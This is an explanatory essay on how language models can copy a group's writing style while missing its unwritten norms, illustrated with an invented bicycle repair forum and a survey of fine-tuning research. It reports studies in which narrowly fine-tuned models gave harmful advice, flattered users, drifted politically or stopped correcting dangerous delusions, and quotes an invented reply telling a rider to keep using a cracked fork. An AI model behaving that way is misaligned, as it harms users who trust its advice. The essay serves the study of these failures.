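# Style imitation and tacit norms in language model agents: how a model can copy a group's voice without its unstated norms, and how to detect the gap

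## What a group's voice and its unstated norms are

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Language models are good at style imitation. Given a few samples of a group's writing, or only the group's name, a model can often produce text that would pass for a member's. Groups also have standards about what to do and what to leave alone, most of which members never write down. A model that answers on a group's behalf can therefore sound like a member while breaking those standards, and a reader who judges the answer by its style may not notice.

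### Voice

A group's voice is the set of recurring features in how its members write or speak: their vocabulary, tone, directness, format and jokes. Voice differs from subject matter and seems to identify a group better. Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, tried to identify eight Reddit forums from their threads alone. Their best style model, a fairly crude statistical one, kept only about 850 words, a mix of very common words and each forum's own jargon. It replaced every other word with its part of speech, which left mostly grammar and slang. The model placed 86.5% of threads correctly on average, compared with 71.1% for the better of two topic-based models and 11.1% for guessing.

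### Norms

A norm is a shared standard of what is acceptable in a group, which members uphold through what they expect of one another and how they react. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, holds that a social norm rests on two beliefs among members. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough of the group follows the norm. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of the group thinks people ought to follow it and may punish those who don't. A member who holds both beliefs prefers to conform, but may stop conforming if either belief is lost.

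A convention needs only the empirical expectation. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands looks odd, but the awkwardness is mostly his, and others have little reason to punish him. Breaking a norm leaves other people worse off, or they feel that it does, so they respond.

A group's norms are therefore not the sum of its members' private opinions. Bicchieri describes groups in which most people dislike a norm but follow it anyway, because each of them sees the others complying and takes that for approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A norm is also more than a regularity in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does regardless of whether others do. The entry also cites the opposite case, a norm without the matching behaviour, from Turnbull's 1972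 study of the Ik. The Ik hunters were starving when he observed them, and they hunted alone so that they would not have to share a kill. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though that norm was the reason they hunted alone.

A sanction is any reaction that penalises a breach, from removal or exclusion to mere silence. Bicchieri's list includes ridicule, ostracism, blacklisting and gossip, while praise and status reward conformity. Scholars disagree somewhat about how essential sanctions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to anthropological evidence of norms that nobody enforces, and it gives a version of Bicchieri's definition in which the expectation that one will conform is enough, without any threat. People sometimes comply simply because they accept that others have a fair claim on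 them. A visible sanction is therefore good evidence of a norm, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that no norm exists.

### What makes a norm tacit

A tacit norm is one that a group's members follow and enforce but have not written down and seldom state. The word comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, even if she holds a wrong theory of it. Polanyi extends the point from bodily skill to judgement. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has practised applying it at the bedside under a teacher. On Polanyi's view, instruction always leaves a gap that pupils have to bridge by their own effort.

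The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi made all this more mysterious than it needs to be. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Somebody is keeping a secret, or it simply hasn't occurred to the person who knows that you need telling.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. Balancing on a bicycle is the example in Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.
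- Collective tacit knowledge depends on sharing in a society's way of life. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, passes on the example of cycling in traffic, which takes a grasp of unspoken conventions that vary from place to place.

Collins gives another example of the collective kind. A martial artist could defeat an opponent in a bout by hitting them over the head with a baseball bat, but it would not be a right move, because what counts as right depends on criteria that practitioners share. An outsider could not learn this from the physics of the blow.

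Somatic tacit knowledge hardly matters for a group's norms, but the difference between relational and collective tacit knowledge does. If a norm is tacit only because nobody thought to mention it, a researcher can ask a long-standing member and get it in a sentence. If it rests on a shared sense of how far is too far, the member may give an answer that is true but doesn't settle the next case. Collins holds that nobody can spell out collective tacit knowledge, as far as we can now foresee. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) objects to the word "collective", arguing that Collins's evidence concerns social interaction and does not establish that anything collective exists beyond it. Someone trying to find out a group's norms can probably leave this disagreement open, since either way they would study how members deal with one another.

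Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a language model could have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, meaning that the model contains rules that it represents only implicitly and that causally affect its behaviour. Collins and Thorne are sceptical. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises their argument, scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on knowledge that forms in the spoken talk of small, closed groups of experts, and language models cannot currently reach that talk. The two positions may be compatible, because a network might well hold implicit rules about language and the world without holding the rules of a particular group. If Budding's argument works, it shows that a model could have learned a tacit norm, but whether it has learned a given one has to be judged from its behaviour.

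### Where voice stops and norm begins

We can't sort voice from norms by content, with wording and tone on one side and serious matters such as safety or honesty on the other. Bicchieri imagines a gang of motorcycle racers who all wear a red bandanna. The bandanna is purely a matter of style, but it is also a norm, because the members think everyone in the gang should wear one and would take offence if someone didn't.

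The same goes for a turn of phrase. If members of a group close every request for help with "thanks in advance", the phrase is a norm, however trivial it looks from outside, when people who leave it out get scolded or get no answer. It is only part of the voice when they get answers as quickly and warmly as everyone else. The test is how members react when the feature is missing, whatever the feature is. A norm can therefore be entirely arbitrary, which makes arbitrary norms useful in experiments.

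Real groups probably often enforce parts of their voice. In all eight forums that Tran and Ostendorf studied, threads whose style was closer to the forum's own tended to get more net upvotes. The correlation ranged from 0.13 in the fitness forum to 0.53 in the politics forum. Closeness in topic showed no such pattern, and in half of the forums its correlation with upvotes was significantly negative. Members may reward people who sound right, but regulars who have absorbed the house style presumably also know better what is worth posting, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations. A feature of voice that correlates with approval may therefore be a norm, but testing this requires looking at what happens to posts that lack it.

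### How a model comes by a voice

A model gets its first and broadest exposure to voices in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, describes the result as a representation of general language use, comparable to a grammar and a lexicon. At this stage the model can draw on many voices but has no settled voice of its own.

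Developers then post-train the model, which gives it its assistant behaviour and default manner. They train it on smaller, selected sets of text and on examples of instructions it should follow, and human raters judge which of its outputs are acceptable. The article describes the aim as "to create a voice out of language", and stresses that the process is not value-neutral, because whoever picks the texts and rates the outputs imposes some standard of what is appropriate. The article also argues that people learn conversational conventions mostly by interacting with others and can seldom state them, but that these conventions leave traces in any collection of language, so a model with enough data has access to them. On this account, the later training determines which conventions show up in the model's output. This is an argument and not an experimental result, but it is a reasonable starting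 point.

A user who wants the voice of one particular group has further options. The simplest is a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a member of the group would. This adds no information about the group, so the model relies on what it has already learned. The user can also paste examples into the prompt, say a dozen real posts, and the model will tend to imitate their style while they remain in the text it is working from. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the group's own writing. This changes the model's internal parameters, so the new style persists without any reminder in the prompt.

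All of this concerns text, but an agent is a language model that also takes actions, through tools or in some environment. The article's example is a bot that fetches information from a database and uses a language model to handle the conversation. On a discussion site, an agent might have permission to close threads, move them or mark a question as solved. These actions can breach a norm just as a sentence can, but they have no tone of voice to check.

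### An invented bicycle repair forum

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. In an online forum, amateur and professional mechanics answer questions about bicycle repair. The forum's voice is short, blunt and full of jargon, and nobody says hello. Members typically answer a long, worried question with five words and a torque setting.

That voice conveys much that nobody on the forum states, including a value, meaning something members put first when considerations conflict. In this invented forum, members put the rider's safety before the cost of parts. Readers can infer this from the many posts that curtly tell owners to bin a component they had hoped to use for another year.

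Members also rightly make an exception to their usual bluntness when a poster reports a crash. They ask whether the poster is hurt before discussing the bike. Bicchieri describes people learning norms by sorting situations into typical cases, so that they come to accept gifts but not bribes, or to share equally while making allowance for need. On her account, the forum's regulars have learned when bluntness is appropriate, even if the change could look inconsistent to an outsider. They would think badly of a member who hadn't learned this.

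Finally, a tacit prohibition is something that members don't do, and would object to, though no rule forbids it. On the invented forum, nobody declares a cracked fork safe after seeing only a photograph. A photograph can't show how deep a crack runs, and the fork holds the front wheel, so if it snaps at speed the rider goes over the handlebars. The regulars all know this, and the forum's posted rules, which deal with spam and swearing, don't mention forks. The prohibition is hard to notice as long as everybody complies. Bicchieri remarks that people feel the force of some deeply internalised norms only when they meet a violation. She is writing about moral norms, such as the one against gratuitous harm, but her remark seems to fit a prohibition like this one just as well.

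Now suppose a newcomer to the invented forum posts a picture of a carbon fork with a thin line near the top, and asks whether it will last the season. A model trained on the forum's posts replies:

> Clearcoat, not structural. Seen loads. Stem bolts to 5 Nm, ride it, stop fretting.

("Clearcoat" is the lacquer over the carbon.) This is a very good imitation. It has the right length, impatience and jargon, and a casual reader would think a regular wrote it. But it also does the one thing no regular would do, and it puts the price of a fork ahead of the rider's safety.

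A regular of this invented forum might have replied, "Can't call that from a photo. Fork off, take it to a shop, don't ride it." That is as blunt as the first reply, so its manner wasn't the problem. Another reply might thank the poster for sharing, regret that a reliable assessment is not possible from an image, and warmly recommend a qualified professional. It would sound like a help desk rather than a member, but it would still obey the prohibition.

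A model can get both the voice and the advice about the fork right and still miss the exception. Suppose the newcomer adds that he went over the handlebars on that bike last night. The reply "Fork's toast. Bin it." matches the group's voice, puts safety first and doesn't declare anything safe from a photograph. The regulars would still wince at it, because they would have first asked whether he had hurt his head.

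## Why a model can learn the voice without the norms, and when it learns both

A model trained on the regulars' posts from the invented forum might miss the exception for crashes, even though the posts contain it. This is partly because of what training rewards, and partly because a body of text leaves much about the norms behind it undetermined. But there is also good evidence that a model can learn norms along with a voice, from experiments in which narrow training changed a model's apparent values as well as its style.

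### Rare exceptions hardly affect the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it assigns a probability at each position to every token that might come next. Its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, measured in nats. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all tokens. Each token has equal weight in that average, so a comma counts as much as a word that determines whether someone rides a broken bike.

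Suppose the invented forum has 10,000 comments of 60 tokens each, or 600,000 tokens in all. In 100 of these comments a regular makes an exception, such as asking a crashed rider about injuries first, and each exception turns on 3 tokens. Say a model that has learned the voice but not the exception has a loss on each of those tokens 4 nats higher than a model that has learned the exception. The probability it gives each token is then about 1/55 of what the other model gives it. The total excess loss is 100 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 nats, which adds only 0.002 nats per token when averaged over all 600,000 tokens.

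Now suppose that 20% of the tokens carry the forum's style, such as its jargon and clipped openings, and that learning the style saves 0.3 nats on each. This raises the probability of the right token by only about a third, but it saves 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 nats per token across the whole forum, thirty times as much as learning the exception. The exception would have to appear in 3,000 of the 10,000 comments for learning it to save as much as learning the style.

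The numbers are invented, but I would be hard to find plausible ones that reverse the order.

The calculation concerns only what a model learns first. A large model that trains on these comments for long enough will probably still achieve the 0.002-nat gain, if only by memorising the hundred threads. But a developer who stops training when the average loss levels off, or who chooses between two models by average loss, could easily end up with one that never learned the exception.

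Experiments confirm that models learn style easily. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports that a small open model quickly learned to answer in a natural, conversational tone. The tuned models' answers also showed no deterioration when compared in meaning with the expected answers. That is reassuring about general quality, but a similarity score can miss a broken norm, because "ride it" and "don't ride it" are very similar sentences. Models can also learn far more distinctive voices. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing often came to like a model's prose once it had trained on everything an author had written, and they praised its idiosyncratic narrative voice.

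### Imitation models and "superficial" alignment

Researchers saw a version of this problem when developers fine-tuned open models on the outputs of stronger commercial ones. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this improved a model's style, persona and instruction following, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the imitations with the originals had trouble seeing the difference.

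*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared models before and after alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make them helpful and safe. At most positions in the text, both versions ranked the same token first. They differed mainly on discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers. Findings like these supported the "superficial alignment" hypothesis, the idea that alignment training mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows.

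However, counting changed tokens is a poor way to judge whether a model has learned a norm. In the invented forum, all the exceptions are in 300 of the 600,000 tokens. A safety disclaimer, which the 2023 study classed as stylistic, may be what a norm requires. The three words "Don't ride it" are the whole point of the regular's reply about the cracked fork.

Later work has complicated the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that most of the token changes it examined were stylistic, but the style affected the substance. Opening with "To find" led a model to restate the question's goal and work in steps, and it then reached correct answers more consistently. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the change from alignment training is superficial, but argues that reasoning ability may be less so.

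Studies of distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a more capable one, suggest that imitation can transfer either a way of working or only its appearance. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that, in competition mathematics, distilled models tried alternatives, revisited earlier steps and expressed doubt much more than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) found that small distilled models copied such patterns "without internalizing the reasoning logic" and sometimes repeated themselves without ever giving an answer. Model size may partly explain the difference. In mathematics, the final answer helps show whether a model has learned the way of working, but a forum reply usually offers no such check.

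### Absence is weak evidence of a prohibition

An exception at least leaves examples in the text. If everyone obeys a tacit prohibition, the only evidence of it in the text is that the prohibited act never appears, and permitted acts can also be absent by chance.

How strongly an act's absence suggests a norm against it depends on how many occasions members had to perform it. Let p be the probability that a member would perform the act on any one occasion if the group permitted it. If the occasions are independent, the chance of never seeing a permitted act in n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that, on a permissive version of the invented forum, one in a hundred replies to a photograph of a cracked fork would declare the fork safe, so p is 0.01. After 100 replies, the chance of having seen no such verdict is still 37%, so more than a third of these permissive forums would look like one with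 a prohibition. After 300 replies, the chance falls to 5%. Reaching 5% takes about 3/p occasions, or about 3,000 for an act that members would perform one time in a thousand.

Only comments on occasions where a norm applies are evidence of that norm, so a million comments about gears add no evidence about a norm for forks. Treating replies as independent can also overstate the evidence. If one careful regular answers all the fork questions, 300 replies may show his habits and little about the forum.

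*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds a formal method on the same idea. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The method starts from a description of the task, which determines how likely each course of action would be without any constraint. It then selects the constraints that make the observed behaviour most likely. Ruling out an act that nobody performed raises the probability of the observed acts. In the simplest case, ruling out an act of probability p multiplies the likelihood of n observations by 1/(1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 fork replies and 20 for 300.

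This requires some prior idea of what people would otherwise have done. Nobody on the invented forum has ever recommended honey as a chain lubricant, but hardly anyone anywhere would, so the absence isn't evidence of a prohibition. A language model has some prior idea of what people would do from the other forums in its pretraining data, so in principle it could learn that this forum is unusually cautious about forks.

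Ordinary training penalizes a model very little for keeping a small chance of breaking the norm. If the model keeps a 1% chance of declaring the fork safe, its extra loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, each time a regular replies in some other way. Over 300 fork replies, the total is 3 nats, or 0.000005 nats per token in the 600,000-token forum. Learning the style reduced the loss by 12,000 times as much. Yet a bot with that remaining 1% chance would tell someone to ride on a cracked fork about once in every hundred fork questions.

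Moderation can weaken the evidence further. When moderators delete a breach and the argument that followed it, a copy of the site made afterwards will often lack both. Without the reaction, a learner has less to help it tell a forbidden act from one nobody had thought of.

### Different norms can fit the same text

Even a large amount of text may fit two norms equally well. For example, a model could learn either of two policies from the invented forum. Policy A is to answer the mechanical question as briefly as possible, and policy B is to look after the rider as briefly as possible.

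| Case on the invented forum | Reply under policy A | Reply under policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes squeak | "Clean the rotor." | "Clean the rotor." |
| Chain skips | "Worn. Replace it." | "Worn. Replace it." |
| Handlebar has a crack | "Bin it." | "Bin it." |
| Wheel is bent after a crash last night | "Bin it." | "You hurt? Hit your head?" |

If the training text contains only cases like the first three, both policies give it the same probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and more text of the same kind doesn't change the odds between them. Which policy the model follows then depends on what it learned in pretraining and post-training, including assistant defaults that may override the group's norm.

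Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call this difficulty unidentifiability. They try to infer a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent does or brings about, from the agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of the reasons are trivial. A constant reward makes every behaviour equally good, and rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The serious reason is that two really different reward functions can both make the observed behaviour optimal. The same problem arises with policies A and B in the first three rows of the table.

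A larger sample doesn't solve this, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ambiguity that remains even with infinite data. The paper notes that the ambiguity is often harmless, because every plausible reward function may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For example, a bot that only answers questions about squeaking brakes can use either policy. Where the difference matters, more varied data helps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. On the forum, a few crash threads would reduce ambiguity that would remain even after a billion brake threads.

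Prohibitions raise a further problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers the shortcut of ignoring an expert's safety constraints and fitting a single reward to all the behaviour. That reward is not guaranteed to generalise if the constraints change or actions start to have different consequences. A model might likewise learn the fork prohibition as a mild reluctance, which is enough on ordinary threads but gives way when a poster begs for a yes. This is only an analogy, because predicting the next token is not inverse reinforcement learning. The tie between policies A and B does not depend on the analogy, since it comes from the text and would arise for any method that learned from that text alone.

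### Narrow training can change much more than style

The loss calculation assumes that a model must learn each exception from the few tokens that express it, but a model might learn voice and values together. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Working out who is speaking makes the rest of a text easier to predict, so pretraining may well teach models to do it. A model that recognised a certain kind of speaker from the jargon would then get that speaker's values without learning them separately, and the 0.06 nats would be enough to teach it both.

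The best-known evidence for something like this is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code, and it then sometimes gave harmful responses to innocent messages such as "I am bored". A later paper by Betley and colleagues described what they called weird generalization, which occurred without harmful training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes one of that paper's results, in which a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century acted as if it were from the 19th century in general.

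Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They asked it eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and had another model score every answer for alignment and coherence. The rate of coherent but misaligned answers rose sharply. But the effect is usually partial. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which used 7,049 matched pairs of good and bad medical advice, found that misaligned answers were infrequent but broad in content.

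Zhang and colleagues also tested text from a real community. They fine-tuned one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site and another on the most downvoted. Both models became broadly misaligned, and the model trained on downvoted answers was worse. One possible explanation they discuss is that further training weakens some of the earlier safety training, so behaviour learned in pretraining returns. Consistent with this, fine-tuned models tended to score worse on some of the same questions as the pretrained model, although the correlation was only about 0.3. A shift after fine-tuning may therefore include values that safety training had suppressed, as well as any the model inferred from the new text.

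*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) comes closest to studying a group's voice. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a commercial model, on small sets of 50 to 200 answers, most of them accurate or at least defensible. One set contained answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose from a free-market point of view. Another contained answers to the same questions from the left. A judge model then scored the tuned models' political lean on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice. The model trained on the free-market answers moved right by 0.19 on average, and the one trained on the left-wing answers moved left by 0.17. Scores on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

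Fifty answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict, written as an HR consultant might write them, moved the model politically left by 0.15, though few people would consider them political training. The pattern also appeared in multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. It was weaker on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, with shifts of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

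### Whose values come with the voice

These findings and the arguments for separation can both be true if a model adopts the values it already associates with a voice, which may differ from those of the group whose text it trained on. On the invented forum, the regulars are blunt and careful. If the blunt amateur mechanics in the pretraining data were mostly reckless, a model trained on the forum could infer a reckless speaker from its style and write "ride it, stop fretting" in the regulars' voice.

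Some evidence suggests that pretraining text supplies the values. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced internal features that drive emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) linked one such feature to quotations from morally questionable characters.

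A direct test has to change the voice while keeping the content fixed. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes one attempt. The author generated factual answers on Wikipedia topics, had a model rewrite them with plenty of swearing, and used two models to filter out rewrites that added hostility or speculation. The author then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the roughly 2,000 answers that remained.

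An automated judge rated many of the new model's replies as badly misaligned. When the author read the 75 with the worst ratings, only 10 seemed clearly malicious, compared with none from a comparison model. The rest were mostly gruff, selfish or odd. One reply that got the lowest possible rating only wished for an FBI file on the band The Doors. The author concluded that all of the replies were consistent with the type of person who swears a lot. This is a small experiment with one main reader, but the result is what the reconciliation predicts. The judge also penalised swearing even when instructed to ignore tone, so automated scores for norms may partly reflect tone.

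Graham and colleagues ran a more controlled version. They had 100 accurate answers about food safety rewritten in the voice of a polished wellness magazine, then tuned a model on them. On prompts in which users expressed dangerous delusions, the original model scored 0.74 for pushback and the tuned model scored 0.58. When a user claimed that a 5G mast was causing intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the mistake, and the tuned model offered sympathy instead. Training on the same facts in a plain scientific voice made the model slightly less credulous than before on every subject tested.

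The rewriting added an attitude as well as a tone, since it framed food as clean or contaminated, pure or compromised. The wellness model's credulity score also rose by 0.27 on control questions, so the judge was probably counting some of the voice as credulity. The drop in pushback is harder to dismiss. None of the 100 answers endorsed a false belief about health, though wellness writing often does.

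The values a model imports with a voice may not fit any group well. Graham and colleagues also trained a model on answers about music in the voice of a snobbish lover of the classics. Its politics moved right overall, but left on the environment and personal relationships. They suggest that a snobbish music professor doesn't correspond neatly to right-wing politics. The model seems to have learned a character along with the mix of opinions it associated with him.

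Terry tested a similar prediction, and it failed. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favourite sports teams from coastal American states and another to name teams from the South, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. On nine questions fixed in advance, both models' answers differed from the original's but mostly resembled each other. Both models expressed more support for the right to bear arms than the original did, and both supported abortion.

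Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent. A list of team names also has almost no voice, which might be why training on it didn't produce a recognisable speaker. This explanation based on voice would deserve more confidence if someone had used it to predict the failure, rather than proposing it afterwards.

A difference in answer length, which is part of voice, can also look like a lasting change in values. In Rao and colleagues' first runs, about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign the misaligned model, and further risky advice no longer had much effect. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

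### What makes voice and values travel together

The method of adaptation matters a good deal. Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with placing five of the training examples in the prompt. On economics questions, the examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did, but on other subjects they usually produced much less. Persona prompts, such as an instruction to answer as a market-minded economist, strongly changed the tone but changed the underlying ideology less coherently. Persona prompts are therefore especially likely to produce a voice without matching values.

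The voice of the training text also affects how far its values spread. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics and music answers in the standard ChatGPT style, keeping the same content, the shift on other subjects shrank, perhaps because a familiar assistant's tone gives the model less evidence of a new speaker. So the features that make a group's writing distinctive may also lead the model to adopt values, right or wrong, along with the voice.

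Stronger learning generally means wider spread. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, misalignment rose as the loss on the training data fell. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, made the relationship more exact. They trained five models either to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, and measured how often the behaviour appeared inside and outside the training subject. Let p_in and p_out be those two rates. Across many training settings, they roughly satisfied

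Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The slope β says how much of an increase in the trained behaviour carries over to another subject. With a slope of 0.63, for example, raising the inside rate from 50% to 84% would take an outside rate of 16% up to about 36%. With a slope of 0.37 it would reach only about 26%.

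Mukherjee and colleagues measured those slopes from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice when they updated only the first three layers of the models or only the last three. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. For flattery, the rates inside and outside the training subject were nearly equal, whichever layers they updated. Flattery is closer to a manner of speaking than unsafe advice is, so this may be another sign that manner spreads more easily than decisions do. Two behaviours are far too few to establish that, however.

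A model's earlier training can also matter. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one task with no system prompt made behaviour it later learned under a particular prompt spread more widely to other contexts, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours. Two developers could therefore train on the same forum and get different amounts of spread if their models had been fine-tuned differently beforehand.

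Predicting which other values a model will learn from its training is difficult. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time, drawn from a list of 66, and measured how this changed the models' choices when other values were in conflict. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would promote the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the values was a better predictor (0.45). Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, found that machine learning researchers correctly predicted a dataset's side effects in only 63% of trials, against 50% by chance.

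Showing a model examples of a particular norm seems to teach it better than describing them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined an extra stage of training on documents about a charter that models should follow. The benefit carried over inconsistently to clauses that the later fine-tuning didn't cover. It shrank further when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those clauses with the same amount of text describing models that complied. For the invented forum, this suggests that a dozen real crash threads would teach the exception better than a long passage explaining that regulars care about injured riders.

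## Establishing what the group's unstated norms are

Testing whether a model follows a group's norms requires a list of those norms that didn't come from the model. Without one, an outsider grading replies on the invented bicycle forum has only his own standards, so he will probably mark down "Fork off, take it to a shop, don't ride it" for rudeness and give top marks to the help-desk reply. If he grades for sounding like a regular, he will give a high mark to the reply that tells the rider to carry on. A second language model is no better as a grader unless it already knows the forum's norms, and nobody has checked that it does.

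The list of norms also has to be finished before anyone reads the model's answers. An evaluator who picks ten of thirty candidate norms afterwards could make almost any model look good, possibly without noticing.

A group's written rules are a starting point, but they leave out a lot. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) audited the guidelines of Reddit communities and found that most rules dealt with civility and formatting. None of the communities explained the ways of writing that the study found their members reward. The rest of the evidence has to come from what members punish, what they approve of and what they can explain.

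### Removed posts

Deleting a post is a sanction, so a moderator's deletions are fairly direct evidence of a norm. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit forums over ten months. They saved comments as they appeared and checked a day later which were gone.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each forum to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate what each forum's moderators would have done with it. Grouping the comments by wording alone would mostly have sorted them by subject, because a deleted comment on a basketball forum is still likely to be about basketball. The researchers grouped forums whose classifiers tended to agree, sorted the comments in each group into topics,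 and had three people read examples from each topic and name the norm.

The study found 8 norms that held in almost every forum, such as those against personal attacks and racist slurs. Another 21 held in clusters of forums, and 15 in single forums. Some of the local norms would surprise an outsider. Moderators in several forums removed comments that only said thank you. On r/AskReddit, they removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule forbade it. A model that writes with an assistant's usual politeness would probably soon break the norm against thank-you comments.

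For 32 of the 100 topics, the readers couldn't tell which norm the comments had broken, perhaps because they were outsiders and couldn't see the surrounding conversation. The classifiers' average F1 score (a measure that combines missed removals and false alarms) was only 71.4% on their own forums, so some of the local norms may be partly classifier error.

Moderators also miss most breaches. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) searched 97 popular forums for comments that broke the eight widely shared norms. Moderators had removed about one in twenty of these comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. They were much more likely to remove pornography than inflammatory political claims. So a comment that stays up isn't necessarily acceptable, and a low removal rate may only mean that moderators were busy.

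Tacit prohibitions pose a worse problem, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues call passive norms. If nobody has thought of breaking a norm, moderators have never had to enforce it, so a classifier trained on removals can't learn it. The invented forum's removal record would be full of spam and swearing but contain no forks.

### Approval

Most comments survive moderation, but members approve of some much more than others. The return potential model describes a norm in terms of this approval. The social psychologist Jay Jackson writes in *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* that he developed it over ten years of field studies. The model represents a norm as a curve. The horizontal axis shows the amount of some behaviour, and the vertical axis shows how much the group approves or disapproves of that amount. The "return" is the reaction a member can expect.

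A curve is more informative than a rule here because many norms concern how much of something is right. Four of its features have names:

- The point of maximum return is the amount of the behaviour that members like best.
- Intensity is how strongly members approve or disapprove, whichever way their feelings go.
- The potential return difference is the total approval on the curve minus the total disapproval. It shows whether the group relies more on reward or on punishment.
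- Crystallization is how far members agree with one another.

Suppose 20 regulars of the invented forum rate five replies to a question about a bent wheel, from −3 (strong disapproval) to +3 (strong approval). All five give the same correct advice about the wheel and say nothing else, but they differ in bluntness. The regulars rate them once for an ordinary question and once for a poster who says he crashed last night. The average ratings, which are as invented as the forum, are these:

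| Bluntness of the reply | Ordinary question | Crash reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0, effusive | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| 1, friendly | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| 2, plain | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| 3, curt | +2.2 | −1.4 |
| 4, insulting | −1.6 | −2.8 |

The point of maximum return moves from curt to friendly when the poster has crashed. Intensity, taken as the average distance from zero, rises from 1.28 to 1.52, so the regulars care more about tone after a crash. The potential return difference falls from +1.2 (3.8 − 2.6) to −0.8 (3.4 − 4.2), which means they shift from mostly rewarding the right tone to mostly punishing the wrong one.

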